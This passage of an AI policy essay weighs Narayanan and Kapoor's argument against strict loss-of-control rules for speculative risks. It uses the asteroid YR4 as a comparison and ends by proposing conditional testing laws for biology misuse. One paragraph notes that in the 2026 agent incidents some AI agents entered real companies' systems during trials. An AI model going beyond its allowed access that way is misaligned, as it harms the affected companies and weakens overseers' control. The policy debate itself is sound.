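Narayanan and Kapoor also object to strict rules on loss of control because it is what they call a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed this kind of risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the question. A 10 percent estimate for nuclear war is different, because more measurement probably would not settle whether a war will happen.

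They also doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on an AI catastrophe. A car insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, so their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

A rule can therefore pass or fail a cost-benefit test depending on which forecaster the government believes. Assessors would face the same problem under the FRONTIER Act. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

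This is a strong objection to a ban that rests only on forecasts. It is much weaker against duties to disclose and test, which help produce the missing evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements. The lack of a reliable estimate also does not show that the risk is small. People who live next to a chemical plant bear its risk whether or not they agree to it, and they can reasonably reject the owner's belief that the plant is safe.

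Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence will come in time. Astronomers could keep measuring the asteroid 2024 YR4 because they knew it could not hit Earth for years, but nobody knows the earliest date an AI catastrophe could happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI systems would have to behave reliably in less important work before anyone trusted them with serious decisions, and that misbehaving systems would fail these earlier trials. The agent incidents of 2026, which happened after their essay, count partly against this because some agents entered real companies' systems during the trials. But the damage was limited and developers could investigate what went wrong, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such failures are engineering problems.

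A conditional law could satisfy some people on both sides. Congress could require developers to check who uses a model's advanced biology features, but only once agreed tests showed that the model gave novices substantial help with a weapon. The rule would cost little beyond the testing unless a model reached that level, and then the duty would apply before anyone had died. Developers would still have a strong reason to lobby over who runs the tests and what counts as substantial help.
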